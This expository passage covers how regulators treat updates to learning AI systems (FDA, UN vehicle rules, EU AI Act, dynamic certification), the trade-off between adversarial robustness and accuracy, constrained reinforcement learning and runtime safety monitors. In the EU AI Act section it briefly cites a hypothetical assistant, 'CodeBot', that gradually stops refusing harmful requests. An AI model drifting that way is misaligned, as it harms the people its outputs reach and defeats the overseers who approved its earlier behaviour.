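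A year later the manufacturer retrains the model and tests it. On makes A and B, the new version flags 945 of 1,000 bleeds and does not flag 1,820 of 2,000 other scans. The lower limits are about 93% for sensitivity and just under 90% for specificity, so the version passes. On make C it flags 52 of 60 bleeds, or 87%, but the lower limit is about 76%, so it fails. The manufacturer can release the new version for makes A and B, record the results and tell users what has changed. It cannot offer the software for make C until a version passes on that make. If the true sensitivity on make C were 94.5%, a test would probably need about 200 bleeds to show it.

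The plan does not cover new intended uses. Suppose the retrained model also turns out to be good at identifying scans that radiologists can skip. Errors in that use would be far more serious, and the FDA would have to review it separately.

A plan also protects only against the failures its protocol measures. On makes A and B, the new version could pass every test in this plan and still miss bleeds that the old version flagged. The manufacturer would have to add a limit on such regressions to prevent this.

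The rules contain one defence against small losses that add up. Many devices reach the market by comparison with an earlier device. If that device has a change control plan, the comparison must use the version the FDA reviewed, not one the manufacturer changed later under the plan. This prevents slightly worse versions from becoming the benchmark for the next company's product. Within a single product, the protection depends on the protocol. A manufacturer that tested each update only against the last one could repeat the gradual decline that Feng and colleagues found in their simulations.

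The FDA's approach is unusual in allowing systems to learn while in use. Under the guidance, a plan can include automatic updates and updates that differ between hospitals or patients. The protocol would then work much like the statistical gates described earlier, with each update going live only if it passes an automatic test. The main obstacle is collecting enough evidence. A hospital that sees 100 brain bleeds a year would need two years to collect the 200 that one such test requires, and someone would have to label them correctly.

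So far, only a small minority of the AI devices that the FDA has authorised have a plan for updates after approval. The final guidance appeared only in December 2024, so many manufacturers designed their products before they knew what the FDA would expect. A plan also takes effort to write and is useful only if the manufacturer can predict its updates. A company that expects to sell the same frozen model for years, or to replace it with a completely different one, gains little. The low uptake therefore shows that most AI devices still reach the market as fixed products, but it is weak evidence that the plans do not work.

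### Software updates on the road

In Europe, Japan and many other countries, an authority has to approve a type of vehicle before the manufacturer can sell it. A United Nations forum writes the common technical rules. Its Regulation No. 156, in force since 2021, covers software updates and requires approval of both the vehicle and the manufacturer's procedures.

The manufacturer must first show that it has a sound system for managing updates. It must be able to identify the software on each vehicle, work out which other systems an update might affect, check that the update is safe, and keep records. A certificate for this system lasts at most three years. The vehicle must reject tampered updates. If an installation fails, the vehicle must restore the previous version or enter a safe state.

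Before each release, the manufacturer assesses whether the update affects anything covered by the vehicle's approval. A new map colour on the dashboard would not, so the manufacturer can record the change and send it out. A retrained pedestrian detector that feeds an approved emergency brake might well, and the manufacturer would then need the authority to extend the approval or grant a new one. Inspectors can use an identification number for the approved software to check whether a vehicle is running it. Regulation No. 157, on systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's attention, uses the same kind of number.

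The procedure suits conventional software better than a retrained network, because the manufacturer must judge the effects of retraining when nobody can say exactly which behaviour has changed. An honest manufacturer could reasonably conclude that every retraining of a safety-related detector affects the approval, while a less careful one could conclude from passing its usual tests that nothing relevant had changed.

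Regulation No. 156 has no separate category for vehicles that learn. It does not explicitly forbid learning in use, but such learning does not fit its update procedure. The regulation defines an update as a package that brings software to a new version, including changes to its settings. The procedure is designed for packages that the manufacturer has assessed before they reach the vehicle. If each shuttle bus adjusted its own detector overnight, there would be no package to assess, and the identification number would soon no longer match the software on the bus.

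A newer draft regulation on automated driving, which a UN working party submitted for adoption in January 2026, relies more on the manufacturer's safety case, an audit of its safety management, and reports from vehicles in service. Authorities would be better able to see how a system behaves after an update, but the manufacturer would still have to show that each version is safe.

In the United States, carmakers certify for themselves that their vehicles meet federal standards, and no authority approves the software before release. The road safety regulator acts afterwards, mainly through recalls. In December 2023, for example, Tesla recalled about two million cars over weak checks on driver attention and sent the remedy as a software update. This system allows very fast updates, but it depends on somebody noticing the fault once the cars are on the road.

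### Learning systems under the EU's AI Act

Two provisions of the European Union's AI Act, a general law on artificial intelligence that entered into force in August 2024, mention systems that continue to learn. Both concern "high-risk" systems, which include many safety components and uses of AI in areas such as employment and education.

Article 15, which covers accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, allows systems to continue learning after release. The provider must eliminate or reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs will influence later inputs, and must address any feedback loops, such as the one in predictive policing.

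Article 43 requires a high-risk system to pass a conformity assessment, a check that it meets the Act's requirements, before it goes on sale. The system must pass another assessment if it is substantially modified. But for a system that continues to learn, changes to the system or its performance do not count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and documented them at the first assessment.

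This resembles the American change control plan but goes further in accepting systems that learn in use. No provider can list future parameter values, so the documentation would presumably have to describe limits, such as a region of permitted parameters or a test that every new version must pass. CodeBot, the imaginary programming assistant that slowly stops refusing harmful requests, would not qualify unless its provider had foreseen that change and shown that the system would still meet the requirements.

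The Act is less demanding than the FDA about who checks those limits. For most of the high-risk uses it lists, the provider carries out the conformity assessment itself. The provider decides which changes to determine in advance, judges whether they are acceptable, and later judges whether the system has stayed within them. An outside body assesses medical devices in the higher risk classes. For everything else, the strength of the rule will depend on how closely national authorities examine the documents afterwards.

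Neither article applies yet. The obligations were due to begin on 2 August 2026 for listed high-risk uses and a year later for AI inside regulated products. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed amendments to simplify how the Act takes effect. The Council of the EU gave its final approval in June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The obligations now begin on 2 December 2027 for the listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products.

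Even then, the two articles will not apply directly to aircraft or road vehicles. For these, EU lawmakers only have to take the Act's technical requirements (Articles 8 to 15) into account when they write the rules for each industry. EASA presents NPA 2025-07 as its response to those requirements, which do not include Article 43. This explains why the aviation proposal excludes systems that continue to learn, even though the Act allows for them. EASA has to take account of the duty to control feedback loops, and excluding online learning is one way to meet it, but EASA has no corresponding duty to accept changes determined in advance.

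Industrial machinery joined this group in 2026. In *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* (2026), Claes-Mikael Ståhl and Giulio Romani of the European Trade Union Confederation object to the move. The Commission, they write, has until August 2028 to transfer the AI safeguards into the separate rules for machinery. They imagine a forklift whose AI braking system fails to recognise a worker stepping out from behind some boxes. The driver gets no warning, and no record shows whether the sensors or the training data were at fault.

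Manufacturers can follow the Act's technical standards in the meantime, but Ståhl and Romani argue that standards cannot create protections that the law does not guarantee. Their forklift example does not depend on learning in use, but such learning would make the problem worse. If the forklift had changed its own parameters since the accident, investigators would need a saved copy of the version running at the time to reproduce the failure.

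### Dynamic certification

All of these rules are for deciding whether a particular system is acceptable for a particular use. Bakirtzis, Carr, Danks and Topcu proposed a more flexible arrangement in *Dynamic Certification for Autonomous Systems* (*Communications of the ACM*, 2023). They argue that a fixed list of tests is the wrong basis for a certificate because nobody can fully specify in advance the conditions an autonomous system will meet on, say, public roads. In their scheme, a certificate lists permitted pairs of use and context, and the authority revises the list as evidence arrives.

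For the shuttle bus, the first certificate might contain a single pair, with carrying passengers as the use and one route in dry daylight as the conditions. Data from that route might then justify adding rain, and later a second route. If the detector did badly in rain, the authority would remove the rain pair and keep the original. Testing has early, transitional and confirmatory phases, and a system can move between them in either direction. Early tests explore what the system can do and where it might fail. Confirmatory tests check a particular use before the authority permits it more widely.

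Approving a system for limited conditions first lets it start work somewhere safe and produce evidence that no laboratory could supply. It also avoids an all-or-nothing decision. Under a conventional approval, an authority worried about fog may have to reject a bus that would be safe in sunshine. Parts of this approach are already in use or planned. The FAA wants to gain experience with experimental aircraft and small drones before it accepts AI in airliners, and under an FDA change control plan, a new make of scanner can be added once the evidence is good enough.

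One objection is that the early stages put people at risk who never agreed to take part. In earlier work with Alex John London, Danks compared staged approval of autonomous systems with drug approval, but a pedestrian on the bus route, unlike a volunteer in a drug trial, has not consented. Supporters can reply that conventional approval also exposes pedestrians to a system with unknown faults, and does so everywhere at once. That reply is convincing if failures in the first context do little harm, as with a slow bus that has a safety driver. It is much weaker for a system whose first serious failure could kill many people.

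The certificate is also only as reliable as the system's ability to recognise its context. A bus certified for dry daylight must detect when fog arrives, but it may be slowest to do so in the conditions where its cameras work worst. A short period without failures in one context also provides little evidence about very rare failures, for the same statistical reasons that apply to any fixed product. If the certificate were widened after every month without failures, its scope could grow much faster than the evidence supporting it.

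Operators and the authority both face practical difficulties. An operator that has bought 1,000 buses needs some assurance that its permission to run them will not suddenly be narrowed, and may therefore resist reporting bad results. The authority needs staff who can interpret a constant flow of data and are willing to withdraw permission for a service that many passengers rely on. It also needs far more staff than a regulator that reviews a product only once.

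Dynamic certification lets the permitted context change as people learn more about the system. The most serious objection to using it for a continually learning system is that the system's parameters change too, so evidence from the dry route may no longer apply to the detector by the time the authority considers rain. The scheme therefore works best for a system that is frozen or updated only occasionally, in distinct versions. To extend it to systems that learn in use, an authority would have to certify a combination of use, context and permitted range of versions, and the manufacturer would have to show that the evidence holds across that whole range.

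### How the rules compare

| Rules | What may change | Who approves it | Evidence needed | Learning in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US aviation (2024 roadmap) | A retrained version, developed offline | The FAA, for each version | Safety assurance of the new version, in proportion to the revision | No accepted method; left to research |
| European aviation (NPA 2025-07, proposed) | A model retrained offline, in functions that cannot fail catastrophically | The aviation authority, through controlled changes | Risk assessment, tests on representative data, monitoring in service | No |
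| US medical devices | Changes listed in an authorised plan; others need a new review if significant | The FDA approves the plan, and the manufacturer then applies it | Results that meet the plan's criteria for each update | Possible if the plan covers it |
| UN vehicle rules (Regulation No. 156) | Any software, by an update package | The manufacturer, or the approval authority if the update affects an approved system | An audited update process and, where needed, new approval tests | No procedure for it |
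| EU AI Act, high-risk systems (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Changes determined and documented in advance; substantial modifications need a new assessment | The provider itself for most listed uses; an outside body for some products | Documents showing continued compliance, and control of feedback loops | Yes, within the limits set in advance |
| Dynamic certification (proposal) | The permitted uses and contexts | The certifying authority, repeatedly | Staged tests and data from service | Only if the certificate also limits the versions |

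## Robustness to altered inputs and accuracy on ordinary ones

The EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be both accurate and robust. In image classification, the best-studied case, making a system more robust has usually made it less accurate. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, lists an ordinary network that correctly classifies 94.78% of the test images in CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. If an attacker can change each colour value by up to 8 steps on a scale of 0 to 255, that network misclassifies every image. A similar network, trained with a method from 2018, correctly classified 44.04% of images under attack, but its accuracy on unaltered images was lower, at 87.14%. Researchers have argued since then about whether that 7.6-point loss was avoidable.

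### Training on the worst case

An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an input, chosen to make a model give a wrong answer. To make attacks comparable, researchers usually require every colour value to stay within a distance ε of the original, typically 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet, a larger collection with 1,000 classes. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered images a model gets right, and robust accuracy is the share it still gets right under attack.

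High accuracy on clean inputs does not protect a model from attacks. *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) tested an ordinary model whose accuracy fell from 97.88% on clean inputs to near zero under most attacks. Measured robust accuracy can also overstate a model's robustness, because a stronger attack may exist. One entry near the top of the leaderboard scored 75.28% under the standard attack and 73.10% under another.

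Adversarial training, the method from 2018, trains the model on attacked images. It looks for parameters θ that solve

min over θ of E[ max over |v| ≤ ε of ℓ(x + v, y; θ) ]

where x is an image, y its correct label, v the perturbation, ℓ the error on one image and E the average over the training data. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem of finding the most damaging perturbation. The outer minimum is ordinary training, but on the damaged image. For a large network nobody can solve the inner problem exactly, so the program approximates it in a few steps, often ten. Each step moves every colour value slightly in the direction that increases the error, then pulls back any value that has gone beyond ε.

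*Revisiting Adversarial Training at Scale* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites an estimate that training with these extra steps takes 3 to 30 times as long as ordinary training. A supplier that retrains its detector every week would need that extra time for each retraining.

### A task where the loss is unavoidable

In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) constructed a task in which no method can avoid the trade-off. In terms of the bus detector, suppose half of the objects are pedestrians (y = +1) and half are posts (y = −1). One strong cue, such as the object's outline, equals y with probability p and −y otherwise. Each of d weak cues, such as faint textures, is drawn from a normal distribution with mean ηy and variance 1.

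When p = 0.95, d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the strong cue is right 95% of the time and each weak cue only 51% of the time. But the average of the weak cues is right 99.9% of the time, because their random variation mostly cancels out. Ordinary training therefore relies on the weak cues.

An attacker who can shift every cue by 2η, or 0.06, can move the mean of the weak cues from ηy to −ηy. The weak cues of a pedestrian then look exactly like those of a post, and a classifier that averages them is right about 0.1% of the time. The strong cue is +1 or −1, so a shift of 0.06 cannot change its sign. A classifier that uses only the strong cue is right 95% of the time, with or without this attack.

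Combining the cues cleverly does not help. After the attack, a typical pedestrian has a strong cue that indicates a pedestrian and weak cues that indicate a post. Some real posts look exactly the same, namely the 5% whose strong cue happens to be wrong. A classifier with 99% clean accuracy makes errors on 1% of all inputs, so it can be wrong on at most a fifth of these natural conflicts (0.01/0.05). It cannot tell them from the attacked inputs, so it also trusts the strong cue in at most a fifth of the attacked conflicts. Those make up 95% of attacked inputs, which gives a robust accuracy of at most 0.2 × 0.95, or 19%. In general, any classifier with clean accuracy 1 − δ satisfies

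robust accuracy ≤ δp / (1 − p)

At 96% clean accuracy, robust accuracy can be at most 76%. Raising clean accuracy to 99% lowers that limit by 57 points, to 19%. More data cannot change this, because the bound holds even for a classifier designed with full knowledge of the distribution.

### Natural error and boundary error

A model can fail under attack because it was already wrong or because the attack changed a correct answer. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, separate the two:

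robust error = natural error + boundary error

Natural error is the share of unaltered inputs that the model gets wrong. Boundary error is the share that it gets right but that lies within ε of its decision boundary, where its answer changes. The adversarially trained network of 2018 had a natural error of 12.9% and a boundary error of 43.1%. The ordinary network had a natural error of 5.2% and a boundary error of 94.8%.

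In an extreme example, Zhang and colleagues divide a line into stripes of width ε that alternate between two classes. A classifier that labels every point correctly has no natural error, but its robust error is 100% because every point is within ε of a stripe of the other class. A classifier that always gives the same answer has no decision boundary, so its robust error is the same as its natural error, 50%.

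The TRADES training method minimises the error on clean images plus a penalty for changing the answer when the image changes slightly. Developers can adjust the penalty's weight to favour lower natural error, which is the error on clean images, or lower boundary error, which arises when a slight change to the image makes a correct answer wrong. On CIFAR-10, TRADES reduced boundary error to 31.8% but raised natural error to 15.1%, which looked like the expected trade-off.

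### Photographs whose classes are far apart

Both constructions depend on classes that overlap or touch. In *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) checked whether classes in real image collections overlap or touch. For each image, they found the nearest image of a different class, measuring distance as the largest difference in any colour value on a scale of 0 to 1.

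| Collection | Usual attack limit ε | Smallest distance between classes in the training images |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 0.1 | 0.737 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.212 |
| House numbers (SVHN) | 0.031 | 0.094 |
| Part of ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.180 |

The last two figures leave out a handful of duplicate or very noisy images. In every collection the classes are more than 2ε apart, so a classifier with perfect clean and robust accuracy exists. To see why, suppose that different classes are always at least 2r apart and that a classifier assigns each image to the nearest class. An unaltered image is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2r from any other. After an attacker moves it by less than r, it is still less than r from its own class and more than r from the others, so the classifier still labels it correctly.

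The proof doesn't show how to train such a classifier. "The nearest class" means all possible images of that class, and a developer has only a sample. Yang and colleagues also acknowledge that the full classes may be closer together than their samples are, though the images that narrow the gap must be rare if the test sets contain none. The datasets also consist of curated photographs, and a bus camera will record many images that a curator would have thrown away.

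The two theoretical results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions. Tsipras and colleagues assume overlapping classes and an attack at least as large as the distance between the class averages, while Yang and colleagues assume separated classes and a smaller attack. For clean photographs and the usual limits on attack size, the measured distances support Yang and colleagues' assumptions. But Tsipras and colleagues had anticipated part of this reply, noting that even where a perfect classifier exists, a network may rely on fragile cues for its accuracy and lose some of that accuracy when robust training stops it from using them.

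If robust classifiers exist, training must be failing to find them. On CIFAR-10, Yang and colleagues' adversarially trained network correctly classified about 93% of attacked training images but only 44% of attacked test images, so much of its robustness did not carry over to new images. Dropout, a standard remedy for overfitting, switches off random units during training. Adding it to TRADES training on images of house numbers raised clean accuracy from 91.85% to 94.10% and robust accuracy from 54.37% to 62.41%. The network trained without dropout was therefore below the trade-off frontier, though an ordinary network with dropout still had a higher clean accuracy of 96.66%.

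### Too few examples

Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy*, explain how correct extra training examples can make a model worse. In a small version of their argument, a model has three inputs, a, b and c, and the true output is a + c, so b is irrelevant. Only c is non-zero in the single training example. Many sets of weights fit this example, and the learning method selects the smallest, which gives a and b zero weight. That weight is correct for b but not for a.

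If we now add a correct example with a = b = 1, c = 0 and an output of 1, the smallest weights that fit both examples give a and b half each. This makes the model better on a and worse on b. If the average square of b in practice is more than three times that of a, the overall error rises, even though the true rule fits both examples perfectly. One more example, in which only b is nonzero, would remove the problem.

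Perturbed images can act like that second example. They force the network to fit fine local detail, and with too little data, it then fits the broader pattern less well. On CIFAR-10, adversarial training reduced accuracy less as the training set grew.

Tsipras and colleagues had observed a seemingly opposite pattern, in which adversarial training sometimes improved clean accuracy when there were few examples and began to reduce it only as the data grew. Raghunathan and colleagues describe a theoretical study by Min and colleagues that can explain both patterns. Under weak attacks, the loss of clean accuracy first grows with more data and then disappears, but it never disappears under attacks strong enough to change the correct answer. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) gives another case in which the loss can persist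 with unlimited data, again for classes drawn from overlapping distributions.

Raghunathan and colleagues' remedy, robust self-training, needs more images but no more human labels. An ordinary model first labels a large set of unlabelled images. The developer then trains a robust model on both sets. With 500,000 extra images, the results on CIFAR-10 were:

| Training | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
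|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| Ordinary, with the extra images | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Adversarial, with the extra images | 91.8% | 58.5% |

Methods can be compared fairly only if they were trained on the same images. In that comparison, adding half a million images reduced the loss of clean accuracy from 7.9 points to 4.6 and raised robust accuracy by almost 13 points. Limited data therefore explains a good part of the loss, but the extra images did not eliminate it.

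### The price of robustness now

Developers have since gone much further in the same direction, mostly by using generated images. The top CIFAR-10 entry on RobustBench used 300 million of them. In *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*, Wu, Song and colleagues (2025) did better still with a different type of network, trained mainly on generated images.

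| CIFAR-10 model | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Natural error | Boundary error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 94.8% | 0.0% | 5.2% | 94.8% |
| Adversarial training (2018) | 87.1% | 44.0% | 12.9% | 43.1% |
| TRADES (2019) | 84.9% | 53.1% | 15.1% | 31.8% |
| Top RobustBench entry (2024) | 93.7% | 73.7% | 6.3% | 20.0% |
| Wu and colleagues (2025) | 95.8% | 75.0% | 4.2% | 20.8% |

The newest model in the table has higher clean accuracy than the ordinary network at the start of the comparison, but ordinary networks have improved too. Bunzel (2026) compared 186 robust models with ordinary ones in *VanillaBench* and reported that the best ordinary model reached 99.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10. By that standard, robustness still lowers accuracy by up to 3.7 points. Some of that gap may have other causes, because ordinary models often have better designs or more real data.

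Harder tasks still show larger gaps. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the top entry on RobustBench has 75.22% clean and 42.66% robust accuracy. Wu and colleagues reached 82.45% clean and 44.07% robust accuracy, while the best ordinary model has 96.08% clean accuracy. On ImageNet, the most robust model in Bunzel's comparison had 78.80% clean accuracy, 12.2 points below the best ordinary one. Among models of the same design, Bunzel found an average drop in clean accuracy of 7.9 points on CIFAR-10, 14.0 on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 on ImageNet. These averages include many older models.

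Larger models and more training data also help. Wang, Li and colleagues trained a model with a billion parameters on about a billion images and raised the record for robust accuracy on ImageNet by 11.4 percentage points, to 71.0%. Clean and robust accuracy have tended to rise together across generations of models. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) tested robust ImageNet models on the same 1,000 images. A model from 2020 had 70.5% clean and 40.0% robust accuracy, and one from 2024 had 79.1% and 53.1%.

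Better methods can improve both clean and robust accuracy without such large models. In *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training*, Huang, Chen and Lin (2026) used the internal features of an image generator to guide the classifier, and improved both accuracies on all three datasets. Even in TRADES, raising the weight does not always trade clean accuracy for robust accuracy. When Wu and colleagues raised it from 3 to 6, clean accuracy fell from 94.35% to 93.07% and robust accuracy fell from 71.31% to 70.69%.

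The choice of training method matters most when only a small loss of accuracy is acceptable. *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026) studied systems that work out where a camera is by matching its picture to stored ones. With plain adversarial training, every version of both models tested lost more than 5 points of accuracy on ordinary images. The new method reached robust scores of 47.3% and 55.3% while losing less than 5 points. Plain training eventually reached 56.1% and 58.3%, but it overtook the new method only after losing 13 to 14 points.

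Whether robustness is worth the loss in clean accuracy depends partly on how often attacks occur. If attackers alter a share q of images, overall accuracy is (1 − q) × clean accuracy + q × robust accuracy. In 2018, the robust network beat the ordinary one on this measure only if q was more than about 15%. Once q exceeds about 5%, Wu and colleagues' model beats an ordinary one that has 99.5% clean accuracy and no robustness. Most cameras will encounter attacks far less often than that. Yang and colleagues worry that designers will therefore give up robustness altogether. But average accuracy is a poor guide for a safety-critical system, because an attacker can choose to strike when an error would do the most harm.

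### Weather, faulty sensors and patches

The risk annex to the European Defence Agency's guidance on trustworthy AI covers more kinds of disturbance than laboratory attacks. Field data may differ from training data in climate, daylight, or sensor position and resolution. Rain and motion blur make individual images uncertain, and a hardware or network fault can repeat, delay or corrupt data. The annex also covers attacks that alter an input to mislead the system while looking normal to a person. It warns that defences may reduce a model's overall performance and efficiency, and that no single defence works against every attack.

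Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 does not predict performance under most of these disturbances. A printed patch changes a small part of the image by a large amount, camouflage can change the whole surface of an object, and fog alters almost every pixel by far more than 8 steps. None of these changes stays within ε. Some protection carries over between types of attack. Wang, Li and colleagues trained their model against perturbations limited by one measure of size, and it also raised the records for two other measures by about 14 and 13 points. But those attacks were digital changes to pixels, so success against them is weak evidence of how a model would handle a patterned coat in the rain.

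The loss of accuracy on ordinary images can also depend on the kind of alteration a network is trained to resist. Raghunathan and colleagues also let an attacker rotate images by up to 30 degrees and shift them by about a tenth of their size, which is closer to the effect of a badly mounted camera. These changes reduced an ordinary network's accuracy from 94.6% to 0.2%. Training on the worst of ten random positions raised accuracy under attack to 73.9% and accuracy on unaltered images slightly, to 95.0%. A correctly labelled photograph taken at an angle is useful training data. When training also included unlabelled images, the two accuracies were 75.1% and 95.8%.

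Most of the annex's remedies are of this kind. It recommends that developers collect data under varied light, weather and sensor positions, fill gaps with synthetic images, and test with added blur and changes in brightness. For deliberate attacks, they should first specify what the attacker can do and then train on suitable examples. For hardware faults, the annex recommends redundant equipment and extra software checks, which need not affect the classifier's accuracy.

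The annex also warns that validation measures can make a system unsafe if they are too loose and inefficient if they are too strict, and it suggests matching them to the application. An error in one frame of a video may do no harm, whereas the same error in a single photograph could decide the outcome. Tolerating occasional errors in video suits brief disturbances, such as a corrupted frame. But fog or a patch on a coat stays in view, so a detector may fail on every frame that matters.

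Even the best robust accuracy is far below a safety target. A model that fails on a quarter of attacked images cannot be the only protection for pedestrians, however accurate it is on ordinary ones.

### How much of the loss is intrinsic

The 7.6-point accuracy loss on CIFAR-10 in 2018 came entirely from the data and method used, because a later model is much more robust than the adversarially trained network and more accurate than the ordinary one. The remaining gap of up to 3.7 points probably has the same causes, since the measured classes are so far apart, but nobody has closed it. The larger gaps on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet are harder to interpret, but they have narrowed with more data and larger models, which suggests that much of what remains is avoidable too.

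An intrinsic loss begins when a disturbance can make images from two classes look the same. In the house-number images, the closest pair from different classes is 0.094 apart, so an attacker who could change each pixel value by 0.047, or 12/255, could turn both into the same picture. One such pair hardly affects accuracy, but larger attacks can make more pairs identical. Fog can turn many images into identical grey blurs that no model can tell apart, however it is trained.

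Raghunathan and colleagues point out that if people cannot notice a perturbation, human vision is a classifier that resists it without losing accuracy. A bus company could use this as a rough test. If people can still recognise the pedestrian in the disturbed image, better data or training should be able to recover most of the detector's lost accuracy. The test is limited because human vision only shows that a detector can be robust at human accuracy. Tsipras and colleagues note that models outscore people on some image benchmarks, possibly by using fragile cues that people ignore. Any accuracy above the human level may therefore depend on cues that an attacker or bad weather can remove.

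## Limits on action and the option to abstain

A detector that fails on a quarter of attacked images can still be part of a safe bus if its errors can do little harm. Engineers can limit what the bus may do, whatever the detector reports. They can also let the detector abstain (give no answer) when its confidence is low and pass the case to a person or a backup. These methods restrict what the current version of a system does with each case, whereas limits on parameter updates restrict which versions can exist. However, a bus under strict limits sometimes brakes unnecessarily, and a person or backup must handle the cases on which the detector abstains.

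### The best policy under a limit

Constrained reinforcement learning keeps two scores. The system earns reward for doing its task and runs up cost for doing harm, for example for every moment a robot spends inside a hazard zone. If R(π) is the expected total reward of a policy π, C(π) its expected total cost and d the highest acceptable cost, the problem is

maximise R(π) subject to C(π) ≤ d

A limit on risk cannot raise the best achievable reward, because it only removes policies from consideration. Suppose fast driving earns the bus company 100 points a day with a risk score of 8, moderate driving earns 90 with a risk score of 2, and slow driving earns 60 with a risk score of 0. The best reward is 100 without a limit, 90 with a risk limit of 2, and 60 with a limit of 0.

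Each unit of safety also loses more reward as the limit tightens. Reducing the cost from 8 to 2 loses less than 2 points of reward per unit, while reducing it from 2 to 0 loses 15 per unit. In general, tightening a limit loses at least as much reward as loosening it by the same amount would gain. The company could toss a coin each morning to choose between two policies and get the average of their rewards at the average of their costs, so the best reward at a limit halfway between two others is at least the average of the best rewards at those two.

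All of this concerns the best possible policies, which training rarely finds. If ordinary training gets stuck on a policy that earns 70, a limit that steers the search towards moderate driving can raise the reward to 90. This is most likely when harmful actions also hurt task performance, as when a robot that keeps hitting obstacles makes no progress. A standard method maximises R(π) − λC(π), raising the penalty λ while the cost is above d and lowering it when the cost is below.

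### Reward and violations in simulated robots

In *CRAX*, Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues (2026) compared an ordinary learning method with seven that take cost into account. They trained each method for 500 million steps from ten random starts, using eight simulated robot tasks at three levels of difficulty. A policy counted as safe if it accumulated fewer than 25 cost points per attempt.

| Task | Ordinary learner: reward | Ordinary learner: cost | Best safe learner: reward | Best safe learner: cost |
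|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach goals among hazards (level 2) | 30.0 | 97.3 | 73.3 | 24.6 |
| Push a block to a goal (level 1) | 64.5 | 227.7 | 64.3 | 24.4 |
| Circle inside a boundary (level 1) | 127.0 | 45.0 | 114.5 | 24.7 |
| Run under a speed limit (level 1) | 5,376 | 1,153 | 2,443 | 12.0 |
| Walk with four of six feet raised (level 3) | 15.6 | 135.9 | 0.1 | 1.4 |

Rewards are comparable only within a row. In the block-pushing task, the best safe learner cut the cost by almost 90% and lost practically no reward. The speed limit more than halved the reward for running, and some of that loss was unavoidable because the task rewards forward movement. In the walking task, every safe learner earned almost no reward. They used under 2 of their 25 permitted cost points, which suggests they probably failed to learn the task. The result therefore doesn't show that safe walking is impossible.

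In the first row, a constrained learner received more reward than an unconstrained one. Some of the hazards at that level are solid and block the robot, so learning to avoid them probably helps it reach goals. That can't be the whole explanation, because one of the other methods gained most of the extra reward without obeying the limit (reward 61.3, cost 126.9).

Tuning mattered at least as much as the limit. On block pushing, changing one general training setting raised the rewards of three constrained methods from 25–34 to 81–82 while their cost stayed at about 25, so they had started far below the trade-off frontier. The ordinary learner's reward was 64.5, though tuning might have improved that too. Tomilin and colleagues also trained one method with limits of 15, 25 and 35, and found that tightening the limit lowered its score much more than loosening it raised the score, as expected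 from the coin-toss argument.

*Stochastic Decision Horizons for Survival-Based Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports similar variation on an older set of eight tasks. The methods it describes cut violations substantially and kept rewards competitive overall, but on one task a variant either exceeded the limit or lost most of its reward.

A limit on expected cost constrains only an average, so it allows rare but severe violations. A learner may also exceed the limit during training and meet it only at the end. On the running task, three of the four methods that Tomilin and colleagues followed through training exceeded the limit along the way, although all four finished within it. In a simulator this harms nobody, but a bus that learned on the road would break the limit among real pedestrians. With camera images as input, the constrained methods earned less reward and no longer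 stayed reliably within the limit, and on five of the eight tasks no method learned anything useful.

### A monitor, a safe region and a backup

Runtime assurance limits individual actions instead of average cost. In May 2016 a student pilot in an F-16 lost consciousness in a tight turn over Arizona, and the aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The instructor shouted three times over the radio for the student to recover. An automatic system then levelled the wings and pulled the aircraft up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground. Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, use this rescue to introduce the method, which works in the same way when the main controller is a neural network. On the bus it would run several times a second:

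1. The learned controller proposes an action, such as continuing at the present speed.
2. The monitor predicts the state of the bus a moment later if it takes that action.
3. The monitor checks whether that state is in the safe region, from which the backup can still prevent harm.
4. If it is, the bus carries out the action. Otherwise the backup takes over, in this case by braking hard.

In symbols, with S as the safe region,

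action = learned action if the predicted state is in S, and backup action otherwise

The safe region is smaller than the set of states in which nothing has gone wrong yet. A bus two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour has not hit anything, but it will. If the bus travels at speed v, brakes at a rate a after a delay τ, and has an obstacle at distance D, it is in the safe region when

vτ + v²/(2a) ≤ D

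If a bus is 12 metres from an obstacle and can brake at 4 metres per second squared, its highest safe speed is 35 km/h if it brakes immediately and 29 km/h if it brakes after half a second. With the same delay on a wet road that halves the braking, the limit is 22 km/h. A monitor that can't detect whether the road is wet has to apply the wet-road limit all the time, so the bus will be slower than necessary when the road is dry.

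Engineers can compute the safe region in advance, which needs little computing on the vehicle but usually makes the region too small. Alternatively, the monitor can simulate the backup's path during operation, which uses current conditions but takes time. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (2026) combines the two by doing most of the calculation beforehand. The rest took 0.03 milliseconds on average and at most 4.13 milliseconds, within a 50-millisecond control cycle.

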